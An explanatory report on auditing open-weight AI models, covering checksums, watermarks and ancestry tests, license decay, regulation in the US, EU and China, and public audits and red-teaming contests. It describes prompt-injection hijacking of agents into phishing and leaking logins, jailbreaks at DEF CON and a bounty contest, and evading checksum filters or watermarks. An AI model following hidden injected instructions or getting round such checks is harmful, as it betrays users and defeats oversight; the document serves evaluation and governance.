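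A finding about a model applies to a specific set of files, which the auditor can identify by their hashes, often called checksums when used this way. With SHA-256, a common method, the checksum of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The two words differ by a single bit when stored on a computer, but their checksums look unrelated.

Compressing Llama 3.1 405B from two bytes per weight to half a byte reduces the file from 810 gigabytes to about 203 and replaces most of the weights with approximations. A fine-tuned copy may be exactly as large as the original, but its checksum differs even if training has changed only one weight.

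If a file's checksum differs from the one the auditor recorded, the auditor did not test that file. The model may still behave the same, because saving the same weights in another format also changes the checksum. Two people with identical files can see different behavior if one adds a web search tool, new instructions or a filter. An audit report should therefore list the checksums and the setup the auditor used.

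Findings about the original differ in how well they carry over to a derivative model:

| Finding about the original | Compressed copy | Fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses dangerous requests | Needs a new test | Needs a new test, even if the fine-tuning data was harmless |
| It accepts one group of job applicants 10 points more often than another | The gap may be similar, but close decisions can change | The gap could be much larger or smaller |
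| An attacker can train it to score 55 on dangerous knowledge | Still true of the original, which remains available | Still true of the original, and this copy may already score higher |
| Its training data excluded certain documents | Still true, if the compression involved no new data | True only of the training before fine-tuning |

Casper and colleagues list compression among the changes known to impair a model's safety. Findings about what an attacker can do with a model carry over best to its derivatives, and they remain true for as long as copies of the original exist. A finding that the model lacks an ability is much less reliable, since anyone who makes a derivative can add that ability.

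### How long a finding lasts

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops being true. A finding about an open-weight file can go out of date even if the file never changes, because conditions outside the file change.

For example, an auditor might report that a model with a particular checksum and no web access stayed below a risk threshold after fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens. If researchers publish a better fine-tuning method, or people give the model a search tool, the auditor's test no longer represents what an attacker could do. A comparison with the models available on the day of the audit may be outdated within weeks.

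Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors examine slow-changing matters such as safety culture at regular intervals, carry out extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and use automated checks for whatever changes quickly. With open weights, a derivative that attracts many users would also be a good reason for an extra review, but the original developer may have had no part in making it and may not know that it exists.

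### Tracing copies by watermark and ancestry

An auditor who finds an unfamiliar model wants to know what it came from. A checksum can identify an exact copy under another name, but not a copy whose weights someone has changed. Casper and colleagues describe two kinds of method that could still trace a changed copy to its source.

A model watermark is a feature the developer adds so that people can recognize the model later. Some watermarks are patterns in the model's output that the software adds as it picks each word, so anyone who runs the model with different software can leave them out. Others are in the weights. The developer may train the model to respond to a secret prompt in an unusual way, or add a faint pattern to their values that a statistical test can detect.

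These watermarks are harder to remove, but ordinary modifications such as fine-tuning, compression and merging with another model can still make current ones undetectable. Some survive deliberate attempts at removal but fail when someone combines several modifications or uses distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's outputs. A stronger pattern would probably last longer, but it is also easier to notice and more likely to affect the model's behavior.

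The alternative is to infer a model's ancestry from its weights, which works even if the developer made no preparations for tracing copies. Training starts from random numbers, so models that different companies train separately end up with unrelated weights. A fine-tuned copy's weights usually stay close to its parent's. Researchers have used these similarities to reconstruct family trees and have developed statistical tests for whether two models were trained independently.

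Comparing two models takes little computation, but mapping how all the models on a platform such as Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may appear in a day. Merged models are also a problem because most of the methods are designed for models with a single parent. Distillation leaves no shared weights to compare, though a recent method that needs only a model's outputs may help. Someone can also alter a model to hide its origin. Watermarks and ancestry tests both sometimes give wrong results, so an auditor should treat a match as evidence and look for confirmation before blaming anyone.

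Developers seem to make little use of provenance methods. Casper and colleagues looked at the technical reports for popular 2025 language models from ten organizations and for several image and video models that people often use to make deepfakes. They found no mention of these methods, although some developers may use them without reporting it.

### Use restrictions that disappear in later copies

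People usually trace a model through what its uploader writes about it. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, tested how well this works for licenses that forbid harmful uses, such as surveillance or malware. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified about a million links between models and the models they came from. They then followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 models with such restrictions.

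The share of descendants whose license still showed the restrictions halved every 1.31 steps, where a step is one modification such as fine-tuning or merging. Starting from 100 percent, that rate leaves about 35 percent after two steps and 7 percent after five. The weights pass from one model to the next automatically, but the restrictions are in a separate text, so each new uploader has to include them again.

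Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could determine a model's status from public records. An outsider could do so for only 38 percent of models one step from the source. The share was above half at some depths between two and four steps, then fell to 26 percent at six and 9 percent at seven. They call seven steps the "governance horizon" because by then at least 80 percent of models lack enough evidence to determine their status. The 38 percent figure is probably more important, since most derivatives are only a few steps from the original.

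License restrictions carried over better among Python packages. Xu and colleagues scored how restrictive the licenses were in packages that depend on strictly licensed ones. The average fell from 1 to 0.42 over two steps of dependency, then mostly leveled off. Each package lists the others it needs in machine-readable form, so the connection remains visible however long the chain becomes.

Xu and colleagues simulated two main remedies for missing license information. In the first, a platform copied restrictions from parent models to their children. This did not improve the horizon until the platform enforced it for more than half of the models with missing information, because many of them have no ancestor with a clear license to copy. The second required every model to declare a license, with restrictive terms as the default where nobody knows the original ones. At 75 percent enforcement,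 this moved the average horizon to nearly 20 steps. A default gives each model a definite label, but it can't recover what the first developer intended.

The study covers one platform at one time and measures only what outsiders can see. A restriction may still legally bind someone who has never read it. Many models also have no restrictions that a later copy could omit. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4 percent of the 500 leading open-weight models it examined had permissive licenses, and only about 21 percent had an acceptable use policy. Apertus 1.5 has a permissive license, but people who download it from Hugging Face must first accept a use policy, which someone who gets a copy elsewhere may never see.

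Copies can move between sites in large numbers. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models that people have adapted for harmful services, found that 79 percent of those on the site CivArchive arrived on April 24, 2025. They came from another site, Civitai, which had introduced stricter content rules the day before. The timing suggests but doesn't prove that the new rules prompted the move. An auditor who checked only Civitai afterwards would have seen an improvement, even though the same models were available on CivArchive.

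### Monitoring after release

Tracing shows where copies are, but an auditor also needs to know what people do with them. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and gathered views from more than 250 participants in three workshops for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which the US standards agency NIST published in March as NIST AI 800-4. The report covers deployed AI systems in general and sorts monitoring into six categories: whether a system works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with it, security, compliance and large-scale effects.

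Open weights come up mainly as an obstacle to measuring large-scale effects. According to the sources Rao and colleagues reviewed, checking how others use a model takes continuing resources, and there may be no central organization to do it. Participants also said many organizations do not check whether people are fine-tuning models to produce child sexual abuse material, which would violate the terms of use. The report does not propose a way to solve these problems.

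Rao and colleagues leave open how monitoring relates to auditing. One useful distinction is that monitoring can continue indefinitely without a verdict, while an auditor has to reach a finding against stated criteria. The auditor can then use monitoring to see when to revisit that finding, for instance when people begin using the model in a way nobody tested.

For open-weight models, most of the available signals are indirect. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of similar company-hosted models, testing derivatives on public sites, and sharing warnings about incidents. But a careful criminal would keep a modified model private. Incident databases could help, but Rao and colleagues note that their records are hard to combine because each database uses its own criteria. Flaw reports from users can reveal problems that automated checks miss. To be useful to an auditor, a report about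 a derivative should identify the exact file the person was running, ideally by checksum.

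## Who can require an audit and act on its result

A flaw report that identifies the exact file helps only if its recipient can act on it. The developer can't recall published weights, so much depends on governments, which may be able to require a test before release, and on the websites and cloud companies that distribute and run the models. American, European and Chinese rules differ in which open models they cover, who tests them, how much the testers can see and what happens after a bad result.

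### The American review and the exemption for open weights

In 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA held a public consultation and then advised the government to monitor open weights rather than restrict them. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a review of the most capable models. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking skills to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

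Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. Because the test is classified, outsiders can't check a finding against the criteria. The test measures only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking would apparently not qualify even if it could help someone make a pathogen.

The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. Officials introduced that distinction on August 4, when they showed companies the framework for carrying out the order. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. It also specifies that it does not restrict open models after their release. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test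 open-weight models* (2026) and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) reported the same exemption, citing unnamed sources.

*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open-weight models made by American companies, while MacCarthy thinks it also covers Chinese ones. The difference may matter little in practice, since a voluntary American review has no authority over a company that publishes its weights from China.

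The framework's security rules do not explain the exemption. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit employees' access. These measures would also work for an open-weight model, because its weights are as secret as any other model's until the developer publishes them.

The exemption was in doubt from the start. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies on August 4 they were considering adding open-weight models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. That condition could exclude most open models, and officials who read "frontier-level" strictly might never review one, because even the best open-weight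 model was about three months behind the frontier in early December.

Outsiders could not confirm the change because the White House kept the framework private. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of models as unresolved.

Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and MacCarthy considers it voluntary in name only, since a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or another intervention. If they are right, the exemption helps open developers more than the word "voluntary" suggests, because it spares them pressure that closed developers face.

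### The December deadline for hiring auditors

In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a separate voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they accepted in early December. By December 31 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

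Several of the six, including Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, publish open-weight models. But the accord doesn't bind Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, or any of the Chinese companies whose open-weight models are better.

The auditors' work itself has no deadline. A company could hire an auditor in December, publish a model's weights in January and receive the auditor's findings in March. If the model were closed, the company could still act on those findings by changing or withdrawing the model. The auditors would also be contractors, or strictly speaking second-party auditors, because the companies choose and pay them.

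### Three bills in Congress

Congress could make audits compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were under consideration on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The **MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would do the testing.
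- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The commerce secretary could block a release.
- The revised **FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, also relies on independent verification organizations, but sets no binding federal safety standards.

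The effect of these bills on open weights would depend largely on what counts as releasing or deploying a model. If publishing the weights counts, requiring approval in advance suits open models particularly well, because the regulator would decide while the developer still had the only copy. If a law covers only models that a company runs for customers, a developer could avoid it by publishing the weights and letting others run them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 closes this gap by defining deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy. The act requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any.

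It also matters which developers a law covers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets coverage thresholds based on computing power, revenue and spending, according to a summary from Trahan's office (2026). Revenue is a poor guide to the danger of an open model, because a company that gives its weights away may earn little from a model that millions of people use. The bill's definition of harm fits open models better. The July text, also from Trahan's office (2026), defines catastrophic risk by the size of the damage from a single incident, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in lost property.

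The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule is easy to apply when the developer runs the model. When someone else has fine-tuned a copy and given it new tools, a court would have to decide who is responsible for what the model did. Companies might stop publishing weights if they were strictly liable for every derivative, but exempting derivatives entirely would let developers ignore modifications they could easily have tested.

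None of the three is law. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders under the SAFE AI Act almost immediately, but most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Open models would match the abilities of today's best closed models well before then, even by the longest estimates of the lag between the two. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem.

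State rules could apply for part of the interim. According to Obernolte's office, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have created a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. But the revised bill and the two competing bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

### When an open model loses its exemption in Europe

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on the models. Article 53 exempts developers from both duties if the model's license lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

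One of the two ways a developer can lose this exemption is through its license. Guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, exclude licenses that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require very large users to get separate permission. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

The other way is for the model to pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model that used less. Researchers usually estimate the number of operations in a model's main training as

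operations ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × tokens of training text

The "weights used" can be far fewer than the total, because many recent models send each token through only part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token.

| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
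| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Almost four times the limit |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | A third of the limit |
| OPEN-1B | 1.61 billion | 400 billion | 3.9 × 10^21 | About 2,600 times below it |

The limit clearly excludes small projects such as OPEN-1B, which partly answers the worry about burdening them. But it also excludes DeepSeek-V3, a strong model in its day, because its developer trained it efficiently. The comparison with Llama shows that computing power is only a loose measure of ability. The Commission's power to designate models individually matters more as training becomes more efficient.

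The Act requires a developer whose model poses systemic risk to evaluate it, including by attacking it, then reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply whether or not the weights are open. The Act does not require an outsider to do the evaluation. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, calls for independent external evaluators as well as the developer's own tests, unless the developer can show that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code also calls for safeguards that are robust to attacks such as fine-tuning, a standard that safeguards added after training don't yet meet.

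The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, with access that may extend to source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

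An order to withdraw an open model would apply to the developer's download page and its service in Europe, but not to the copies that others already have. The risk of a fine would still give the developer a reason to test before publishing, at least if it has business in Europe to lose.

### China's filing duty and its voluntary framework

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so Chinese rules matter to users everywhere. The best-known Chinese document on the subject is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. The framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, is guidance and imposes no duties of its own. Version 2.0, released a year earlier, listed risks that developers should manage, including the spread of defects from open models to the products built on them.

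The main binding duty comes from China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. A company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public in China a service that could influence public opinion. The rules don't apply to companies that offer no such service there. Z.ai therefore needs clearance for a public chatbot in China, but uploading GLM-5.3 to an American website does not obviously require any.

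Under a 2024 TC260 technical document, the company or an assessor it hires writes at least 2,000 test questions for such an assessment and checks a sample of at least 1,000 answers. Of the sampled answers, 90 percent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

Unlike the American review, this is a test with published pass marks. But the assessor measures how the service responds, mostly to questions about forbidden content, and does not measure what a modified copy of the model could do.

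| Rules | Which open models | Who tests, with what access | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review | None under the framework of August 4, though officials planned to add frontier-level ones | Federal officials, with the unreleased model for up to 30 days | No power in the order to stop a release |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Advanced models, depending on the definition of release | Independent verification organizations | The regulator can refuse approval |
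| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Advanced models, depending on the definition of deployment | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary can block the release |
| EU AI Act | Those with systemic risk | The developer, outside evaluators under the Code, and the Commission if it chooses | Orders to fix or withdraw the model, and fines |
| China's Interim Measures | Those behind a public service in China | The company or an assessor it hires, using the service's answers | No clearance for the service |

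### Government tests that need no permission

A government can also test a model after its release, regardless of the rules in the developer's country. In September 2025, CAISI tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's consent because the weights were public.

One of its tests measured agent hijacking. The evaluators gave an AI agent an ordinary task, hid a malicious instruction in the material it had to read, and checked whether the agent followed it. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the instruction than agents running the American models tested. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. In another test, when the evaluators used a common technique for getting around refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly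 malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, and it chose both the tests and the comparison. Others can repeat the work on the same weights, which limits how far CAISI could slant the results. The hijacking result is useful to any business that runs the model as published, because attackers could hijack its agents. The 94 percent figure is less useful to an auditor, because a person who wants harmful answers can remove the refusals from an open model.

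*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites AISI's July 2026 estimate that leading open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking skills. Officials who find a dangerous hacking skill in an unreleased closed model may therefore have about half a year to fix vulnerable software before an open model has the same skill, though one could arrive sooner.

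Neither institute can order a company to do anything based on these tests. Their findings have an effect when others use them, such as businesses choosing a model or website operators deciding whether to host it.

### Whether a ban on a failed model could work

MacCarthy thinks the United States could enforce the ban he wants on failed models, including open ones. He argues people who want such a model would have to download it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach all these companies. He quotes the opposing view from the journalist Tony Peng, who thinks published weights spread around the world in minutes. On that view, a ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them".

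Peng is roughly right about speed. The 217 gigabytes of GLM-5.3 download in about half an hour (217 × 8 ÷ 1 ≈ 1,740 seconds) over a connection of one gigabit per second, which many homes can get. A data center with a connection ten times faster needs about three minutes.

Regulators are much slower. CAISI needed 22 days for GLM-5.2, and in that time a model as popular as GLM-5.3 would get about 300,000 downloads. Many of those downloads are automatic repeats by the same users, but even a small fraction would leave thousands of copies that no order to Hugging Face could reach.

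Whether those copies matter depends on who wants one. A casual user gets a model from a well-known site or uses it through someone else's service. If Hugging Face and the big hosting companies drop the model, this person has to find another source, judge whether the file is safe to open and obtain suitable hardware. Many will give up or choose a legal model instead. MacCarthy compares such models to other goods on the dark web, which remain available but don't appeal to ordinary people and businesses. He also points out that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people break the law. The comparison with guns is weak, because somebody has to manufacture and ship each gun, while copying a file costs almost nothing. His copyright example is closer. Piracy has survived decades of enforcement, yet most people pay for legal services.

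A ban on a single site achieves less, as the move of image models from Civitai to CivArchive suggests. Civitai's stricter rules would barely have delayed a determined user, though a casual user who had never heard of CivArchive would have noticed them.

Cloud companies are a more promising point of control for the largest models. GLM-5.3 needs at least three graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would cost about $75,000 at the price Solaiman and colleagues gave, so most people would have to rent them. But a cloud company doesn't normally inspect the files its customers load. If it looked for a banned model's checksum, a customer could get past it by changing one weight. Ancestry tests would catch more of these copies, but the company would have to be allowed to examine every customer's private models. A criminal group or government agency can also buy its own hardware or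 rent abroad. Compression and better chips will make the same model cheaper to run each year.

A ban would therefore work best against harms that many unskilled people cause, such as fake sexual images of real people, and least well against skilled hackers, who are officials' main worry about GLM-5.3. It would also take the model away from people who defend computer systems, who are more likely than attackers to obey the ban.

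This balance depends on when an order is given. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The tightest chokepoint comes earlier, while the developer has the only copy, and an order then stops both casual and determined users. American and European authorities can give such an order to companies in their own territory if their laws allow it, but only the Chinese authorities can give one to Moonshot or Z.ai.

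MacCarthy accepts that jurisdiction is the hard part, and proposes that the United States cooperate with China on narrow technical risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. To strengthen the American position, he would require safety tests before any model could be sold in the United States, whether open or closed, foreign or domestic. Hedlin would rather have the United States develop its own safer open-weight models, so that businesses have less reason to rely on Chinese ones. That could change which models most businesses use, but an attacker could still choose the most dangerous one.

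## How members of the public test models, and what they find

A regulator can act only on failures that somebody has found, and expert auditors overlook some that ordinary users notice quickly. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) gives two reasons. The auditors may lack the cultural knowledge or experience to recognize a harm, and some failures appear only when people use a system in ways the auditors did not expect. Researchers and companies have therefore tried several ways of involving the public, from user-led audits to cash prizes for finding failures.

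### End-user audits

An end-user audit is a test designed and led by ordinary users or an affected community. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) proposed the method because experts test only the hypotheses that occur to them. The main obstacle is that a user would normally have to judge thousands of outputs to show a developer a pattern and not just an anecdote.

Lam and colleagues built a tool called IndieLabel that predicts most of those judgments. They tried it on Perspective API, a service that scores how toxic a comment is, which publishers such as The New York Times use to moderate discussions. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the steps:

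1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample includes extra comments near the borderline.
2. In about 30 seconds, the tool trains a small model to predict how this user would rate a much larger collection. To do so, it draws on the ratings that individual people gave when Perspective's developers collected training data.
3. The user chooses a topic, such as a group of related insults, and sees where Perspective's scores differ from the predicted ratings.
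4. The user picks examples, writes notes on what is wrong with the scores, and sends the developer a report.

An audit of several topics takes about half an hour. The 17 non-technical participants found the same problems that experts had reported, along with some that had received little attention. Perspective missed veiled forms of hate that perpetuate stigma, and it flagged slurs that marginalized communities have reclaimed.

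Some participants objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when a commenter used it as an insult, while others wanted it banned in every context. A developer who averaged their ratings would get a score that neither group wanted. Most of the user's opinions in such an audit are also predicted by IndieLabel, so an apparent disagreement with Perspective may be a prediction error. The user can catch these errors when choosing examples for the report, but not in the totals.

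In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight model that makes images from text. They organized the work as two connected loops. In the "investigate" loop, a user tries prompts, inspects the images, reflects on who might be harmed and writes a report. In the "deliberate" loop, other people discuss and check the report, which may give someone an idea for a new test.

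Forty-five students at an American university spent 40 minutes testing the model and could then use a discussion forum for three weeks. They filed 164 reports, and in 74 percent of them they compared the results of different prompts, which the tool could show side by side. One student saw nothing wrong with the images of "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to those of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Another found that the model drew huge houses for white Americans and small, dark ones for African Americans.

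The students' reports focused on race and gender, which made up 69 percent of the 205 labels they used for affected groups. Nobody filed a report about some combinations of subjects, such as education and disability. Students who looked at more of the tool's sample audits reported problems at a higher rate, but they often submitted close variations on the samples. Deng and colleagues found dozens of reports hard to interpret, perhaps because the form did not ask users to imagine a specific use for the images.

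The researchers paid 84 other people to check the reports, to separate sound ones from weak ones. On average, about 80 percent of the checkers understood why the person who wrote a report considered the images harmful. In a few cases, however, every member of the research team understood the harm but most of the checkers did not, so a majority vote would have thrown out the report. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reports came from members of marginalized groups who were scarce among the checkers.

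Ten people who evaluate AI systems in industry reviewed the reports and found them useful. They paid particular attention to reports that had surprised other students, because surprise suggested what might get noticed on social media. This is a sensible way to protect a company's reputation, but it would give familiar harms lower priority, even when they are serious.

### Tests built around a community

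The students in these studies drew on their own experience, but they used a tool that researchers had designed for everyone. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, asked a community to help design the tools. They held four one-hour workshops with 22 teachers at two public elementary schools in Hawai'i, where the state requires schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture. The teachers described problems they had encountered, judged sample outputs from ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and sketched tools to help them check such outputs.

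They named five kinds of cultural misrepresentation:

- **False information.** ChatGPT had confused two traditional stories about the demigod Māui, which one teacher's students had to learn under state standards.
- **Superficial references.** Asked for a math puzzle for children in Honolulu, a chatbot wrote one about picking pineapples, a fruit that many of the teachers associated with plantations and colonization.
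- **Western accounts of history.** One teacher complained that AI tools gave the American government's view of events and left out that of Queen Lili'uokalani.
- **Lack of diversity.** The children in a generated picture of a Hawaiian classroom all looked Polynesian, though a teacher estimated that about 30 percent of the school's students were white.
- **A culture stuck in the past.** Teachers thought the "modern classroom" looked like one from the 1980s.

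The teachers' designs also showed that they wanted to know who had written a source and who had taught that person, because versions of a Hawaiian story differ legitimately from one storyteller to another. An outside expert might easily assume that finding a source is enough, since that is the usual way to check a factual claim.

Zhao and colleagues did not turn these ideas into a finished test, so the study can't show how often either chatbot makes such mistakes. But it shows that living in a place is not enough to recognize them. In one workshop, some teachers saw no bias in the pineapple puzzle, and the participants had never heard of the carved bamboo stamp that an image generator had drawn wrongly. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another workshop expected many newcomers from the mainland to use such images without questioning them.

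*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación et al., 2026) collected evidence from everyday use instead. Its browser extension lets people submit a ChatGPT conversation with a short form about what they were trying to do, how it went and how satisfied they were. Other communities could replace these questions with their own. In a two-week trial, 26 college students submitted 206 reports, and the researchers could analyze 194 of them.

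The students gave their conversations an average rating of 4.19 out of 5, yet 45 of the 194, or about 23 percent, did not meet the students' goals. Conversations with follow-up questions failed 30 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for single exchanges. A company that treats long conversations as a sign of interest would therefore misread some of them. One student asked 16 follow-up questions and gave a rating of 4, but noted that about a tenth of what ChatGPT wrote was inaccurate, which would not have been clear from the transcript alone.

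Participants chose which conversations to report, so the 23 percent is not ChatGPT's failure rate among students in general. They also could not report mistakes they did not notice. The researchers counted a failure only when the student's rating or comments indicated one, and found seven cases of factual error, which they consider a minimum. An expert who checked the facts in the other transcripts might have found more, because users often cannot tell whether an answer is true, even though they are the best judges of whether it was useful to them.

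### How many tries a rare failure takes

Simple arithmetic shows why the choice of testers can matter more than their number. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 10 percent of tries in one language and never does so in any other. A public event collects 3,000 tries, but only one in 500 is in that language, which makes six. Each of the six has a 90 percent chance of going well, so the chance that at least one fails is

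1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 0.47

If speakers of the language make just 30 tries, the chance is 1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96.

| Test | Tries in the language | Chance that the failure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tries by a general crowd | 6 | 47% |
| 15,000 tries by a general crowd | 30 | 96% |
| 30 tries by speakers | 30 | 96% |

The general crowd would have to be five times larger to match 30 tries by speakers. Testers also have to recognize the failure, and one who pastes in a machine-translated question may not realize that the answer is harmful. If testers notice only half of the failures they see, the general crowd's chance of finding this one falls from 47 to 26 percent (1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 0.26).

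The calculation assumes the tries are independent. If all 30 speakers copy the same example, as some of the students in the *WeAudit* study nearly did, their tries may reveal little more than a single try would. Organizers can reduce this problem by asking people to start with their own work or neighborhood before seeing any examples.

Finding a failure is also much easier than measuring how often it happens. If three of the 30 tries fail, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 26 percent. Open weights make extra runs cheaper, but an auditor who wants a more precise figure still needs the speakers to write more questions and judge the answers.

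### Public red teaming and bounties

Public red-teaming events bring in many more people and ask them to make a model misbehave. The best-known early one took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 2,000 people took part, including students as well as hackers. They tested chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI and Meta. Participants bypassed the safeguards and got the chatbots to give instructions for illegal activities.

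*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) examines the event alongside five red-teaming exercises run by AI companies, and notes that the companies do not disclose all their methods. A public event is more open in this respect, because thousands of people see how it works. But outsiders can still learn little from it if the organizers publish only a total instead of detailed results.

Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long contest with AISI in spring 2025, offering $171,800 in prizes to people who could make AI agents do any of 44 harmful things. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times, or 3.4 percent of the time. This rate is very poor evidence of how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary use or how often anyone would come to harm, because participants were trying to cause failures and had reason to reuse any method that worked. Such a contest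 is still good evidence that determined people can break a safeguard.

In August 2025, OpenAI held a contest for an open-weight model. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it offered $500,000 for flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its two open models, which runs on most computers with 16 gigabytes of memory. Entrants could therefore test the model at home instead of sharing a company's servers. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries. A top-20 team from MCML, a German research center for machine learning, studied weaknesses in safeguards that depend on the model reasoning about whether to answer a request.

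This contest was open to the public, but an entry like that is the work of specialists and contributes something different from what the Hawaiian teachers did. OpenAI's own staff had already fine-tuned a copy of the larger model to measure its worst-case capability, and the contest added thousands of people with other ideas about how the safeguards might fail. The contest was less suited to finding harms that take no ingenuity to elicit. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety' Practices*, points out that OpenAI wanted "novel" vulnerabilities. An entrant who showed that the model still had a well-known bias would presumably have won nothing, even though the bias might affect more users than an obscure attack.

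The contest also came too late to affect the release, because OpenAI announced it on the day it published the weights. The findings could still help OpenAI train its next model and help others protect the systems they built on this one. If OpenAI had wanted the findings to inform its decision to release the weights, it could have hosted the model for the contest before publishing them, as in a staged release.

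### Dividing the work between people and AI

Most members of the public have never attacked a model and don't know where to begin. Park and colleagues tested whether AI could help them. In February 2026, 71 students tried to find failures in a shopping assistant based on Gemini 2.5. Each had 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with three AI programs. One suggested attacks, such as asking which supplements a sick parent could take instead of medicine they couldn't afford. Another pointed out possible failures in the finished conversation, and the third drafted a report.

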